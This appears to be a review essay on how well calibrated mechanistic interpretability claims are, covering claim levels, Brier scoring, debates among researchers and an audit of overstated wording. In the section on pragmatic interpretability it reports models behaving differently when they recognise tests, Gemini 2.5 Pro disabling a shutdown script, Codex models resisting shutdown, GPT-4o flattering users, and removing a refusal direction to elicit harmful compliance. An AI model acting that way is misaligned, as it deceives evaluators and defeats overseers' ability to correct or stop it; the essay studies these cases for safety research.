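# How well calibrated are interpretability researchers' claims about mechanisms?

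## Claims about mechanisms and how to score confidence in them

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but the training process sets the numbers that determine its behaviour, so researchers have to study the trained network to work out how it produces that behaviour. They make mechanistic claims, which are statements about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how.

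Some researchers state claims about mechanisms flatly, and others add many reservations. Later researchers have re-tested a number of these claims, so we can ask whether the confidence was warranted. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, says that a first description of what a component does is only a hypothesis until someone validates it, and that researchers in the field have commonly treated such hypotheses as conclusions. It is hard to measure how often they did so, and how often the hypotheses turned out to be wrong, because authors almost never attach a probability to their claims.

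### A small example

A language model is given the prompt "The capital of France is" and continues it with "Paris". The model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, which it updates layer by layer. It uses the list for the last token, "is", to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and "Paris" gets the highest.

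At the start, the list at "is" holds no information about France. Attention heads, the transformer components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, have to bring it there. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, has 144 of them, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Suppose a researcher notices that a head in layer 7 copies information from "France" to "is", and that a head in a later layer takes this information as input and raises the logit of "Paris". The two heads and the connections between them would make up a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out the task.

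Researchers use ablations to test whether the model depends on the heads, which observation alone cannot settle. They remove or overwrite part of the network's internal activity and see what changes. The crudest ablation sets a head's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a circuit in GPT-2 small and found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over a set of similar sentences, which removes whatever varies between those sentences, such as a name, and keeps what they have in common.

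Activation patching is an ablation that replaces activity from one input with activity recorded on another. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", records the output of the head in layer 7, and inserts it while the model processes the prompt about France. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues point out, using this same pair, that the experiment cannot detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

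Faithfulness is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task. To measure it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the result with the full model. If the logit for "Paris" exceeds the logit for "Rome" by 4 in the full model and by 3 in the circuit alone, the circuit has recovered 75% of the difference.

Researchers also look for units smaller than heads. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that the researcher interprets as standing for a concept, in this case perhaps France. Single neurons make poor features because many of them respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of one neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing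 them in overlapping combinations. To separate these overlapping concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. On the France prompt, it might show a few dozen active features out of many thousands. The researcher then reads other texts that activate each feature and gives it a name, which is a claim about what the feature represents.

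### Six claim levels and five outcomes

All of these findings could appear in one paper, but each would commit its author to a very different claim. The table sorts them by claim level, meaning what the author asserts.

| Claim level | What the author asserts | A sentence a paper might print |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A component or direction with a certain property is there | "A head in layer 7 attends from the last token to the country's name." |
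| Effect on tested inputs | Intervening on it changes behaviour on the prompts tried | "Patching this head changes the answer on 92% of our prompts." |
| Completeness | The explanation omits nothing the model relies on for the task | "These nine heads account for the model's ability to name capitals." |
| Generality | The finding extends to other inputs or other models | "Language models recall capitals through heads of this type." |
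| Uniqueness or meaning | This is the one mechanism, or the part stands for exactly this concept | "This is the capital-city circuit, and this feature represents France." |
| Practical use | Knowing the mechanism lets people do something they want to do | "Editing this feature corrects geographical errors without side effects." |

Evidence for a claim at one level often doesn't support a claim at another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these gaps. A successful patching experiment shows that some set of components can change the behaviour, but it doesn't justify calling that set "the mechanism", because other sets may change the behaviour equally well through redundant pathways. A feature that lines up with honesty in one collection of texts may line up just as well with formality, if the honest texts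 also happen to be the formal ones. Both cases raise the problem of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence can single out one explanation among its rivals.

A claim can meet one level without meeting every level below it. For example, editing a feature might correct the model's geography even though the researcher has misnamed the feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a comparable scale for features alone, running from "some decoder can find the information" to "the explanation predicts results it was not fitted to", and also warns that its levels do not in general imply one another.

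A claim can be sorted into one of five categories based on later work. It has held if it passed later tests that could have refuted it. It has been narrowed if it is true only within tighter bounds than its author gave, for example if the heads supply the capitals of European countries but not of African ones. It has been reinterpreted if the measurements stand but their meaning changes, for example if patching still turns "Paris" into "Rome" but the head carries the language associated with the country rather than the country itself. It has been overturned if the original effect fails to recur or a better test contradicts it. It remains untested if nobody has published a test that it could have failed, however often other authors cite it.

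Joshi and colleagues used a coarser scale when they checked what had become of published claims: replicated, partially replicated, failed, or no evidence. Narrowing and reinterpretation would both count as partial replication on that scale. Separating them is useful because narrowing tends to affect the level of generality and reinterpretation the level of meaning. So an outcome applies to a claim at a given level, not to a whole paper. In the case of the head that carries language, the author was right about its existence and effect but wrong about its meaning, and would have made no mistake by claiming only the effect.

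### How authors state confidence

Researchers express much of their confidence in a claim through verbs and articles. Joshi and colleagues wrote a codebook for a pilot study of claim language. It treats "correlates with" and "is decodable from" as claims of association, "mediates" and "causally affects" as claims about interventions, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" as claims about the mechanism itself. They acknowledge that the last group is ambiguous. An author who writes "the circuit" may mean that there is only one, or may mean the one under discussion, a naming habit the field took from neuroscience and engineering.

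Wang and colleagues hedge to different degrees within a single paper: they "claim" that their circuit carries out a certain algorithm, "hypothesize" that some backup heads exist because of a technique applied in training, and "speculate" about why certain heads push against the right answer. They also list checks that they skipped for lack of time. A reader can rank the three statements by confidence but cannot tell whether "speculate" means 20% or 50% confidence. Joshi and colleagues coded hedged claims as if they had no hedge, because they wanted to capture what a reader skimming an abstract might take away. Anyone who studies calibration needs to take the hedges into account, because authors use them to express doubt.

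A few proposals would replace such wording with graded evidence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests letter grades from A to E. It also suggests a checklist for circuit claims, with a language model searching a paper's text for explicit evidence on each item. These grades rank claims by their support, but converting them into probabilities would require tracking how often claims with a given grade held up.

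Papers rarely give numerical error rates, and those they give usually apply to a procedure rather than to an author's beliefs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes a method that certified 220 of 223 audited claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism, in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. It also scores a forecast of the resources needed for certification, which fell within the predicted range for nine in ten of the claims. Without such a method, the paper reports, a researcher relying on an estimate from 100 prompts would accept a narrowly false claim 38% of the time.

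Metric scores are far more common, and they are easy to mistake for probabilities. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance. That figure is a ratio of two measured quantities, like the 3 out of 4 in the example of Paris and Rome, not their confidence in the circuit. A researcher can be nearly certain of the ratio while doubting that the circuit is how the model does the task. Unlike a probability, the ratio can also exceed 100%. If the circuit leaves out heads that push against the right answer, that answer's lead may be larger in the circuit than in the full model.

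A perfect faithfulness score also does not guarantee a correct explanation. Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which a model runs two identical circuits, either of which is enough for it to succeed. A researcher who finds only one would get a perfect score with an explanation that omits half of what the model uses. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that a circuit's measured faithfulness is also highly sensitive to how the researcher performs the ablation, even though that choice presumably does not affect whether the claim is true.

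In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) extend the point to other metrics with the slogan "Validation is not identification". For example, steering a model with an SAE feature shows that the feature has a causal effect, but leaves open whether its dictionary is the right way to divide up the model's activations. A high score should still raise a reader's confidence, but how much depends on how often explanations with similar scores have turned out to be right, which can't be determined from the score alone.

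### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely an author's stated confidence matches how often their claims prove true. If an author makes 100 claims with 70% confidence, about 70 of them should turn out true. If fewer do, the author is overconfident. Both the idea and the usual way of scoring it come largely from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, examined 85 rain forecasts made at the US Weather Bureau and found that it rained about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more.

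The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For n claims with probabilities p and outcomes y:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose the paper on capitals had given a probability for each of four claims, and later work had settled all four.

| Invented claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
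|---|---|---|---|
| A head in layer 7 attends to the country's name | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Patching it changes the answer on most tested prompts | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Nine heads account for the whole ability | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The same heads work when the question is phrased differently | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |

The squared differences add up to 0.70, so the score is 0.175. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Asserting all four claims with certainty would have scored the same, because the one failure would add 1 to the total. On average, forecasters get the best score by stating the probability they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". His original version of the score adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles the figures above.

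The author in the example stated 75% on average, and three of the four claims came true, so the overall confidence was right, but the Brier score measures more than that. *Calibration in Context* (2026) gives the standard breakdown of the score's expected value as miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Discrimination is the credit for giving true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by assigning every claim the overall success rate. For the four claims above, it is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19.

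The Brier score depends on more than calibration, so a low score does not prove good calibration, as Hoessly (2025) stresses in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. An author who gives 80% confidence to a hundred claims that all prove true gets an excellent score of 0.04 but is underconfident by 20 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated author can also score well above zero. If claims are true with probability q and their author states exactly q, the expected score is q − q², which is 0.21 when q is 70%. Scores are therefore a poor way to compare authors' calibration across two research areas if one area's claims are mostly easy ones about existence and the other's are mostly hard ones about generality.

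The formula uses only ones and zeros, so a scorer first has to split a narrowed or reinterpreted claim by level. For example, if attention heads are claimed to supply capital cities in general but do so only for Europe, the claim about their effect on tested inputs scores 1 and the claim about generality scores 0. The scorer leaves untested claims out of the average, because counting them as true would reward authors whose claims nobody has checked.

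A claim that is later revised was not necessarily overconfident. Claims held with 70% confidence should fail 30% of the time. Ten independent claims of this kind should produce about three failures, and the chance of none is under 3%, so an author with no failures was probably too cautious. But even a perfectly calibrated author would see five or more of the ten fail about 15% of the time. A single famous reversal is therefore almost no evidence about calibration, unless the author had been close to certain.

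### Scoring claims after the fact

Authors rarely gave probabilities at the time, so anyone judging the field's calibration has to do it in retrospect, from claims that other people chose to re-test. They choose famous papers more often than obscure ones. Suppose researchers hold a hundred claims at 80% confidence, and eighty are true. If critics re-test the twenty that look most doubtful and ten fail, the published success rate is 50%, and the field looks badly overconfident even though it was perfectly calibrated. The bias could also run the other way, if researchers mostly re-test results that they trust enough to build on. Famous papers may be more careful or may make bolder claims, and nobody can correct for the focus on them without knowing which. Joshi and colleagues searched for replications in citations, GitHub issues, forum posts and authors' retrospectives, but even a search this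 broad would miss attempts that people abandoned without reporting them.

The other difficulty is that the scorer must turn words into probabilities. Sherman Kent, an early theorist of intelligence analysis, complained in 1964 that phrases about likelihood in official estimates misled the people who had to act on them. If an author wrote that a head "encodes" the country and the claim failed, the penalty is 0.49 if the scorer reads the verb as 70% and 0.90 if the scorer reads it as 95%, though the author gave neither number. A scorer can report the result under several readings, or use comparisons that only require ranking claims by confidence, such as whether flatly stated claims held up more often than hedged ones. These comparisons can show that authors knew which of their claims were weaker, but not whether they were too confident in all of them.

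## Four views of the field's confidence

Researchers disagree about whether the field is overconfident, and some doubt that confidence in mechanisms is the right thing to measure. Critics say the field makes stronger claims than its evidence supports. Defenders reply that authors hedge and that the field corrects its own mistakes. Others think many claims are too vague to be right or wrong, and still others think a claimed mechanism matters less than what people can do with it. Some researchers hold parts of several views.

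### Claims outrun the evidence

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, has made a detailed case for this view. In 2023 he criticised much of the interpretability research done for AI safety, beginning with how researchers choose their examples. He applied this criticism to feature visualisation, a technique that generates an image to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. A well-known 2017 paper opened with visualisations that anyone could describe, but Casper found others, from a deep layer of an image classifier, much harder to make sense of. He accepted vivid examples that help the reader, but objected to papers that argue from one hand-picked example after another.

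Casper's reasoning was partly statistical. A large network contains so many neurons and subnetworks that a researcher who examines enough of them will find some that seem to fit a coherent story, and authors seldom corrected for how many they had examined. Even a subnetwork that performs a task may reveal little about the full model, because researchers have gotten networks to perform tasks by deleting the parameters that don't help, without training the rest. Casper suspected similar selection in the choice of tasks. Authors rarely explained their choices, and the tasks were usually so simple that a person could easily guess at a mechanism.

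Casper thought that the papers made fairly compelling cases for their proposed mechanisms, and that two left little room for plausible doubt. His main complaint was that the researchers had not shown that their explanations helped engineers do anything better than they could with other methods. He worried more about whether the mechanisms generalized and had practical use than about whether they existed or had an effect on the tested inputs.

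Casper returned to the subject in May 2024, when Anthropic published a paper on sparse autoencoders in one of its large commercial models. He had assigned probabilities to ten possible achievements beforehand. He praised the experiments but thought the paper oversold them. He singled out one sentence, "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", which could mean that some of the features make sense to people or that the method makes large models intelligible in general. Casper called such sentences motte-and-bailey claims, because an author can promote the ambitious reading and retreat to the modest one when challenged. He also wanted a harder test of whether the features help change a model's behaviour. Researchers would choose the changes before looking at the features, then compare the results with those of established methods such as fine-tuning.

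Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, listing techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the classifier to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. A DeepMind team spent months tracing a mechanism in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the components it identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

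Hendrycks and Hiscott expect such failures. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave out most of what they contain. It is likely to omit the unusual cases first, and those are often the dangerous ones.

Their list shows that enthusiasm has repeatedly exceeded results, but not how often, because they chose the cases to illustrate failure and did not count the findings that held up. Several of the cases also concern whether a technique is useful rather than whether a particular claim about a mechanism is true. The article recommends representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and which Hendrycks helped develop.

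Critics also worry about what policymakers are told. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, describes how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) presented the "black box" problem, that nobody can follow the logic behind a model's conclusions. In a 2023 briefing to the US president, and later in evidence to the UK Parliament, the firm asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack.

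The sentence was false, and Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known that. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had told a US Senate forum the same thing, admitted under questioning that it was untrue. Carmack said that he had not proofread the statement and called it "clearly incorrect". The claim was convenient for the firm because the case for regulating open models would be weaker if the black-box problem were solved. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, supports open-source AI and warns that overbearing regulation could make the West lose its lead.

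The way Anthropic presented its research seemed to Casper to have contributed to the mistake, but the evidence for that is thin. The firm did not say which advancements it had in mind, and it first made the claim months before the paper Casper was reviewing came out, so at most it could have relied on earlier publicity.

### The field hedges and corrects itself

Several people replied to Casper that the error was a16z's. Anthropic's researchers had never said that interpretability was solved. In their 2024 paper, they discussed their inability to evaluate the features properly and acknowledged that it was unclear whether they were measuring what they fundamentally cared about. Chris Olah, who led the research, told *The New York Times* that many challenges remained, although the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. Casper accepted that Olah and his colleagues had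 been clear about the work still to do, but he expected that headline claims like the one about "interpretable features" contributed to the misconception. Another commenter thought it at least somewhat reasonable to ask authors to write defensively, so that others could not misuse their words, but granted that this might not be worth the extra effort.

The replies are right about a16z, because a scorer measuring calibration should not blame researchers for an investor's claim. But researchers are responsible for their own headline sentences. If a caveat deep in a paper contradicts the abstract, the scorer has to decide which expresses what the authors believed.

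In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on language and AI, defends the field more broadly. He recommends going "claim by claim" instead of dismissing whole areas. He gives examples of improvements that came from interpretability, in answer to the charge that there have been none. In 2013, two researchers used a new method of analysing image classifiers to build one that set a record. More recently, the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue patterns seen earlier in a text) led to better designs for a rival family of language models. Induction heads do not appear on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list.

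Potts is less positive about safety, where he says he still has no success story. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or explain it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term. In his essay he defends the field's value, but he does not argue that researchers state the right amount of confidence. A discovery can inspire a better design even if the original explanation of it was partly wrong.

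Better evidence of hedging comes from researchers' criticisms of their own field. Sharkey and colleagues complain in their review that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. Casper is a co-author, and so are Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Nanda of DeepMind, whose teams produced some of the field's most prominent work. Nanda writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that deep problems in interpretability "prevent very confident conclusions". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a leading enthusiast for the research, but Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* quotes him as writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

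In July 2025 the podcaster Robert Wiblin suggested to Nanda that later research had often shown popular interpretability results to be wrong or weaker than they seemed, and asked for an example. Nanda chose a paper on ROME, a method for editing a model's factual knowledge. In the paper, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. The edit seemed to have replaced one fact with another. But if a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome".

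Nanda compares the model's memory to a database. The edit probably didn't replace the record that put the tower in Paris, but added new records that outweighed it and were strong enough to affect answers to unrelated questions. The original effect was real, and Nanda thinks it did reveal rich structure in what the model knows, but its interpretation changed. The difference matters because someone who believes they have deleted dangerous knowledge from a model may only have suppressed it. Nanda concluded that several explanations often fit the same results and "it's easy to be overconfident in one".

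Self-correction of this sort is good for the field, but it doesn't show that the authors were well calibrated to begin with. If they were 95% sure of interpretations that their colleagues regularly revised a year or two later, they would be overconfident even though the field was correcting itself. Researchers can also be modest about AI in general and still be overconfident about a particular attention head.

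### Many claims lack a stated target

Casper and his critics could argue indefinitely about a sentence with two meanings, and Joshi and colleagues think this problem is widespread. They borrow the term "estimand" from causal inference, where it means the quantity that would answer a researcher's question if known exactly. They note that most interpretability papers do not state their estimand.

Their running example is refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Suppose a paper claims that a certain layer contains "the refusal mechanism". This could mean that the layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, that changing those activations changes how often it refuses, or that on a particular occasion when the model gave in to a harmful request, different activations in that layer would have made it refuse. These are claims about association, intervention and counterfactuals,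 the three rungs of a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and each needs stronger evidence than the one before.

Now suppose another team finds that the intervention does nothing against a new way of tricking the model, and reports that the claim has failed. The original team replies that it was describing only the prompts it had tested. Each team is right under its own reading of the claim, so a scorer could enter either 0 or 1 in the Brier formula. In a pilot audit, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of published claims can be read more strongly than their evidence supports, which they attribute to immature terminology rather than unreliable findings. If so, it is too early to call the researchers who made those claims overconfident, because nobody has established which reading they were confident in.

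Even a precise claim can face a problem of identifiability, where several explanations fit the same evidence. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. Until researchers find an experiment that distinguishes between the explanations, they should claim only what all of them have in common.

This argument only partly justifies postponing judgement. Many claims are already specific enough to score, such as a claim that patching a head changes the answer on a given set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues also concede that evidence for counterfactual claims is exceptionally difficult to obtain, so some of the most important claims could go unscored for a very long time. Vagueness also lets authors attract attention with the strong reading of a sentence while only having to defend the weak one,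 which was Casper's complaint. Exempting every vague claim from scoring would reward them for this.

### Success on a task matters more than the mechanism

Nanda's team at DeepMind used to aim for a complete account of how networks work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain that they gave this up because they had found that it is "easy to fool ourselves" and that progress on internal measures was hard to interpret. For instance, they spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned more from trying to use them than from improving their technical scores.

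They now judge research by proxy tasks, which are objective tests that researchers can run on today's models to track progress towards a goal they cannot yet test directly, such as detecting deception in future systems. To check whether a task is a good proxy, researchers should ask if success would make them believe they were closer to the goal. They should also try the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals.

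Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests before the model's release, its rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations associated with awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than anything the team got from sparse autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues stress that this worked even though the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

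The programme still allows claims about mechanisms, as long as they lead to predictions about behaviour. If a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and anyone can check whether it does. Nanda and colleagues trust such a result more than a report that a feature is "causally meaningful" and seems to represent a concept. These predictions also suit the Brier score, because they clearly come true or fail. Researchers who adopted the programme could therefore produce much better data on calibration than the field has now, even though confidence in mechanisms is not their main concern.

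Nanda thinks interpretability can be useful without being highly reliable. He told Wiblin that a medium-reliability method for finding deceptive AI would be incredibly helpful, because developers should combine several imperfect safeguards anyway.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task does not show when the method will keep working. Many different internal structures could produce the same success, and some of them would fail in the situation that matters. Researchers can rely on the result elsewhere only if their evidence rules out the structures that would fail, so they still have to ask about the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues cite methods that worked until conditions changed, such as edits to a model's knowledge that no longer held when users rephrased the question.

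Some of the pragmatists' own examples support the objection. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction Lindsey's team subtracted might have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case the intervention could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't believe this happened, but if it did, the 8% figure means something quite different, and the only way to find out is to learn more about what the direction represents. Lindsey's team also found several directions that stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not bring out the hidden behaviour. All of them would have counted as successes if the task had been only to stop those remarks.

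Another of their cases involved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it complied every time. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this clarification. Nanda's team could only speculate about why, because they had no access to those models' internals.

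The pragmatists warn that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now", and miss strategic deception completely. They propose to keep trying to break their own proxies and to test them under new conditions. This will catch some failures, but only under conditions that somebody thinks to try. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits than before.

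### Where the views divide

The four views lead to different expectations about five questions. Their proponents have not stated all of them, but each follows from the arguments above.

| Question | Claims outrun evidence | The field hedges and corrects itself | Claims lack a stated target | Task success matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does wording exceed evidence? | Yes, especially in abstracts and publicity | Seldom, if readers take the caveats into account | Often impossible to say, because the wording has several readings | Sometimes, but a measured result on a task limits the harm |
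| Do findings survive re-testing? | Many shrink or fail on new inputs and against simple baselines | The core observations mostly hold, and researchers narrow or reinterpret the rest | It depends on which reading the re-test examines | Findings that passed a practical test hold up better than those backed only by internal metrics |
| Can researchers single out one mechanism? | Rarely, and authors tend to settle on the first story that fits | Sometimes, after several rounds of criticism | Only with explicit assumptions; otherwise they identify a group of explanations | Usually not, and they can often do without it |
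| Can researchers predict results? | They expect too much, particularly of practical benefits | Fairly well, and better as evidence builds up | Only for claims with a stated quantity and conditions | They should have to, since prediction is the best test of understanding |
| What do safety decisions need? | Tools that beat the alternatives on realistic problems | Behavioural testing now, with interpretability as a growing supplement | A statement of when a result will carry over | Measured help on closely related tasks, as one safeguard among several |

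The critics and the defenders both expect later work to revise many claims, so re-tests alone will not settle their dispute. They disagree about what the authors believed beforehand. The defenders are right if authors had hedged most of the claims that failed, but the critics have the better case if authors hedged those claims no more than the ones that held.

Nanda's team and Joshi and colleagues both accept that methods can fail when conditions change. Nanda's team expects researchers to discover most of these failures by testing widely, while Joshi and colleagues think researchers must know what a method relies on to foresee them. One way to test these views would be to have researchers forecast where methods that had succeeded on one task would stop working, and see whether those who knew more about the mechanism made better forecasts.

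## Does the wording of papers exceed their evidence?

Two audits, one by Joshi and colleagues and one by Lin and Liu, examined samples of papers to see whether their claims go beyond their experiments. Joshi and colleagues compared the verbs in each claim with the kind of experiment that supported it. Lin and Liu looked for the assumptions that would justify inferring the claim from the experiment. Neither audit measures calibration directly, since an author can overstate the evidence for something that turns out to be true. But the critics complain mainly about wording, and these audits are the only attempts to count how often it goes beyond the evidence.

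### The three rungs and the gap score

Joshi and colleagues placed both evidence and wording on Pearl's ladder, which rises from association through intervention to counterfactuals.

Researchers have evidence of association when they only observe the model. For example, they might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations. If a probe on layer 12 can tell positive from negative texts with 92% accuracy, then sentiment is decodable from layer 12, but the model may not use this information. Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT in which researchers removed the information that probes had used to identify parts of speech, and the model predicted words almost as well as before.

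To get evidence from an intervention, researchers have to change something inside the model, for example by patching, ablation or steering, and measure the average effect over a set of prompts.

Counterfactual claims concern one particular run. If a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", one such claim would be that it would have answered "Rome" on that run if its layer 5 activations had been those it produces for the Colosseum. Pearl's method for evaluating such claims has three steps: infer the background conditions that led to the actual outcome, change the one thing of interest, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step.

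This is debatable, because a researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without the patch, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But Joshi and colleagues point out that a patch also alters how the rest of the network processes what it receives, so the result may partly reflect how the researcher made the patch.

They then assigned methods and wording to the rungs as follows.

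| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probes, attention patterns, lists of active SAE features | "correlates with", "predicts", "activates on" |
| 2. Intervention | Activation patching, ablation, steering, weight editing | "causally affects", "influences", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness, causal scrubbing (a test of whether a proposed mechanism fully explains a behaviour) | "encodes", "stores", "performs", "is responsible for", "the circuit" |

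The gap score is the rung of the wording minus the rung of the method, or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose the researcher studying capital cities patches two heads, sees the answer change from "Paris" to "Rome", and writes "This is the circuit for naming capitals". The patching is on rung 2 and "the circuit" is on rung 3, so the gap is 1. If the researcher had written "These heads causally affect the model's answer", the gap would be 0. To justify "the circuit", the researcher would have to show that the model fails without these heads and rule out other routes to the answer.

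Because the audit counts negative scores as zero, an author who patches a head but reports only a correlation gets the same score as one whose wording fits the evidence. The audit could therefore find overstatement but not understatement.

### About half of claims have a gap

Joshi and colleagues chose 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 to cover the main methods rather than sampling at random. The papers contained 186 claims, of which 185 received a valid score. The wording exceeded the evidence in 99 of the 185 (53.5%), by one rung in 76 claims and by two rungs in 23. The uncertainty interval for this share is about 44% to 63%. Claims from the same paper tend to be phrased in similar ways, so these 185 provide less information than 185 independent claims would.

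Joshi and colleagues identified 12 gaps that depended entirely on a definite article or a conventional verb. When they reclassified these as having no gap, the rate fell to 47.0%.

The average rate was highest in the 16 papers on circuit discovery, at 0.64, and lowest in the seven applied papers, at 0.35. The other types fell between 0.45 and 0.50. Applied researchers tend to report what a tool achieved, with sentences such as "probes fail to generalise", so they need the verbs on the top rung less often. Their lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that they are more careful.

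Gaps between wording and evidence were about as common in abstracts (53.3% of 135 claims) as in the rest of the papers (52.9% of 51 claims). Joshi and colleagues conclude that the strong verbs are a habit throughout the field rather than a result of squeezing findings into a short summary. The similar rates also count against the idea that authors overstate mainly to attract attention, since abstracts should then have more gaps. However, the coding ignored hedges, so the rates would be equal even if authors used the same verbs in both places but added more reservations in the body.

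Explicit hedges seem to have been rare in the claims themselves, since the coding notes mention a hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims with gaps. But authors often put their reservations in a different sentence, and the audit did not count those. Wang and colleagues, for instance, say that their circuit "implements" an algorithm, but they mention "remaining gaps in our understanding" in the abstract and admit in the introduction that the circuit failed the hardest tests. They also define a circuit as the part of a model "responsible for" some behaviour. Joshi and colleagues put that phrase on the top rung, so a claim could be coded as having a gap merely because its author applied the usual definition of "circuit".

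### How much depends on the coding

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, did most of the coding. It read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs, following written definitions and worked examples. Humans defined the rungs, reviewed the examples and arranged for 43 claims to be checked against the original papers. Of these, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared. No two people coded the claims independently.

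Joshi and colleagues compared seven language models on the full set of claims. The models agreed moderately on the gap score, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek V3 found gaps in 34.4% of claims and Mistral Large in 65.6%, a wider range than the uncertainty interval. In this comparison, Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9%, well below the headline figure from its original coding. It agreed most with Sonnet 4, also from Anthropic, which suggests that related models may judge claims in similar ways. Agreement between models is therefore weaker support than agreement between independent people would be.

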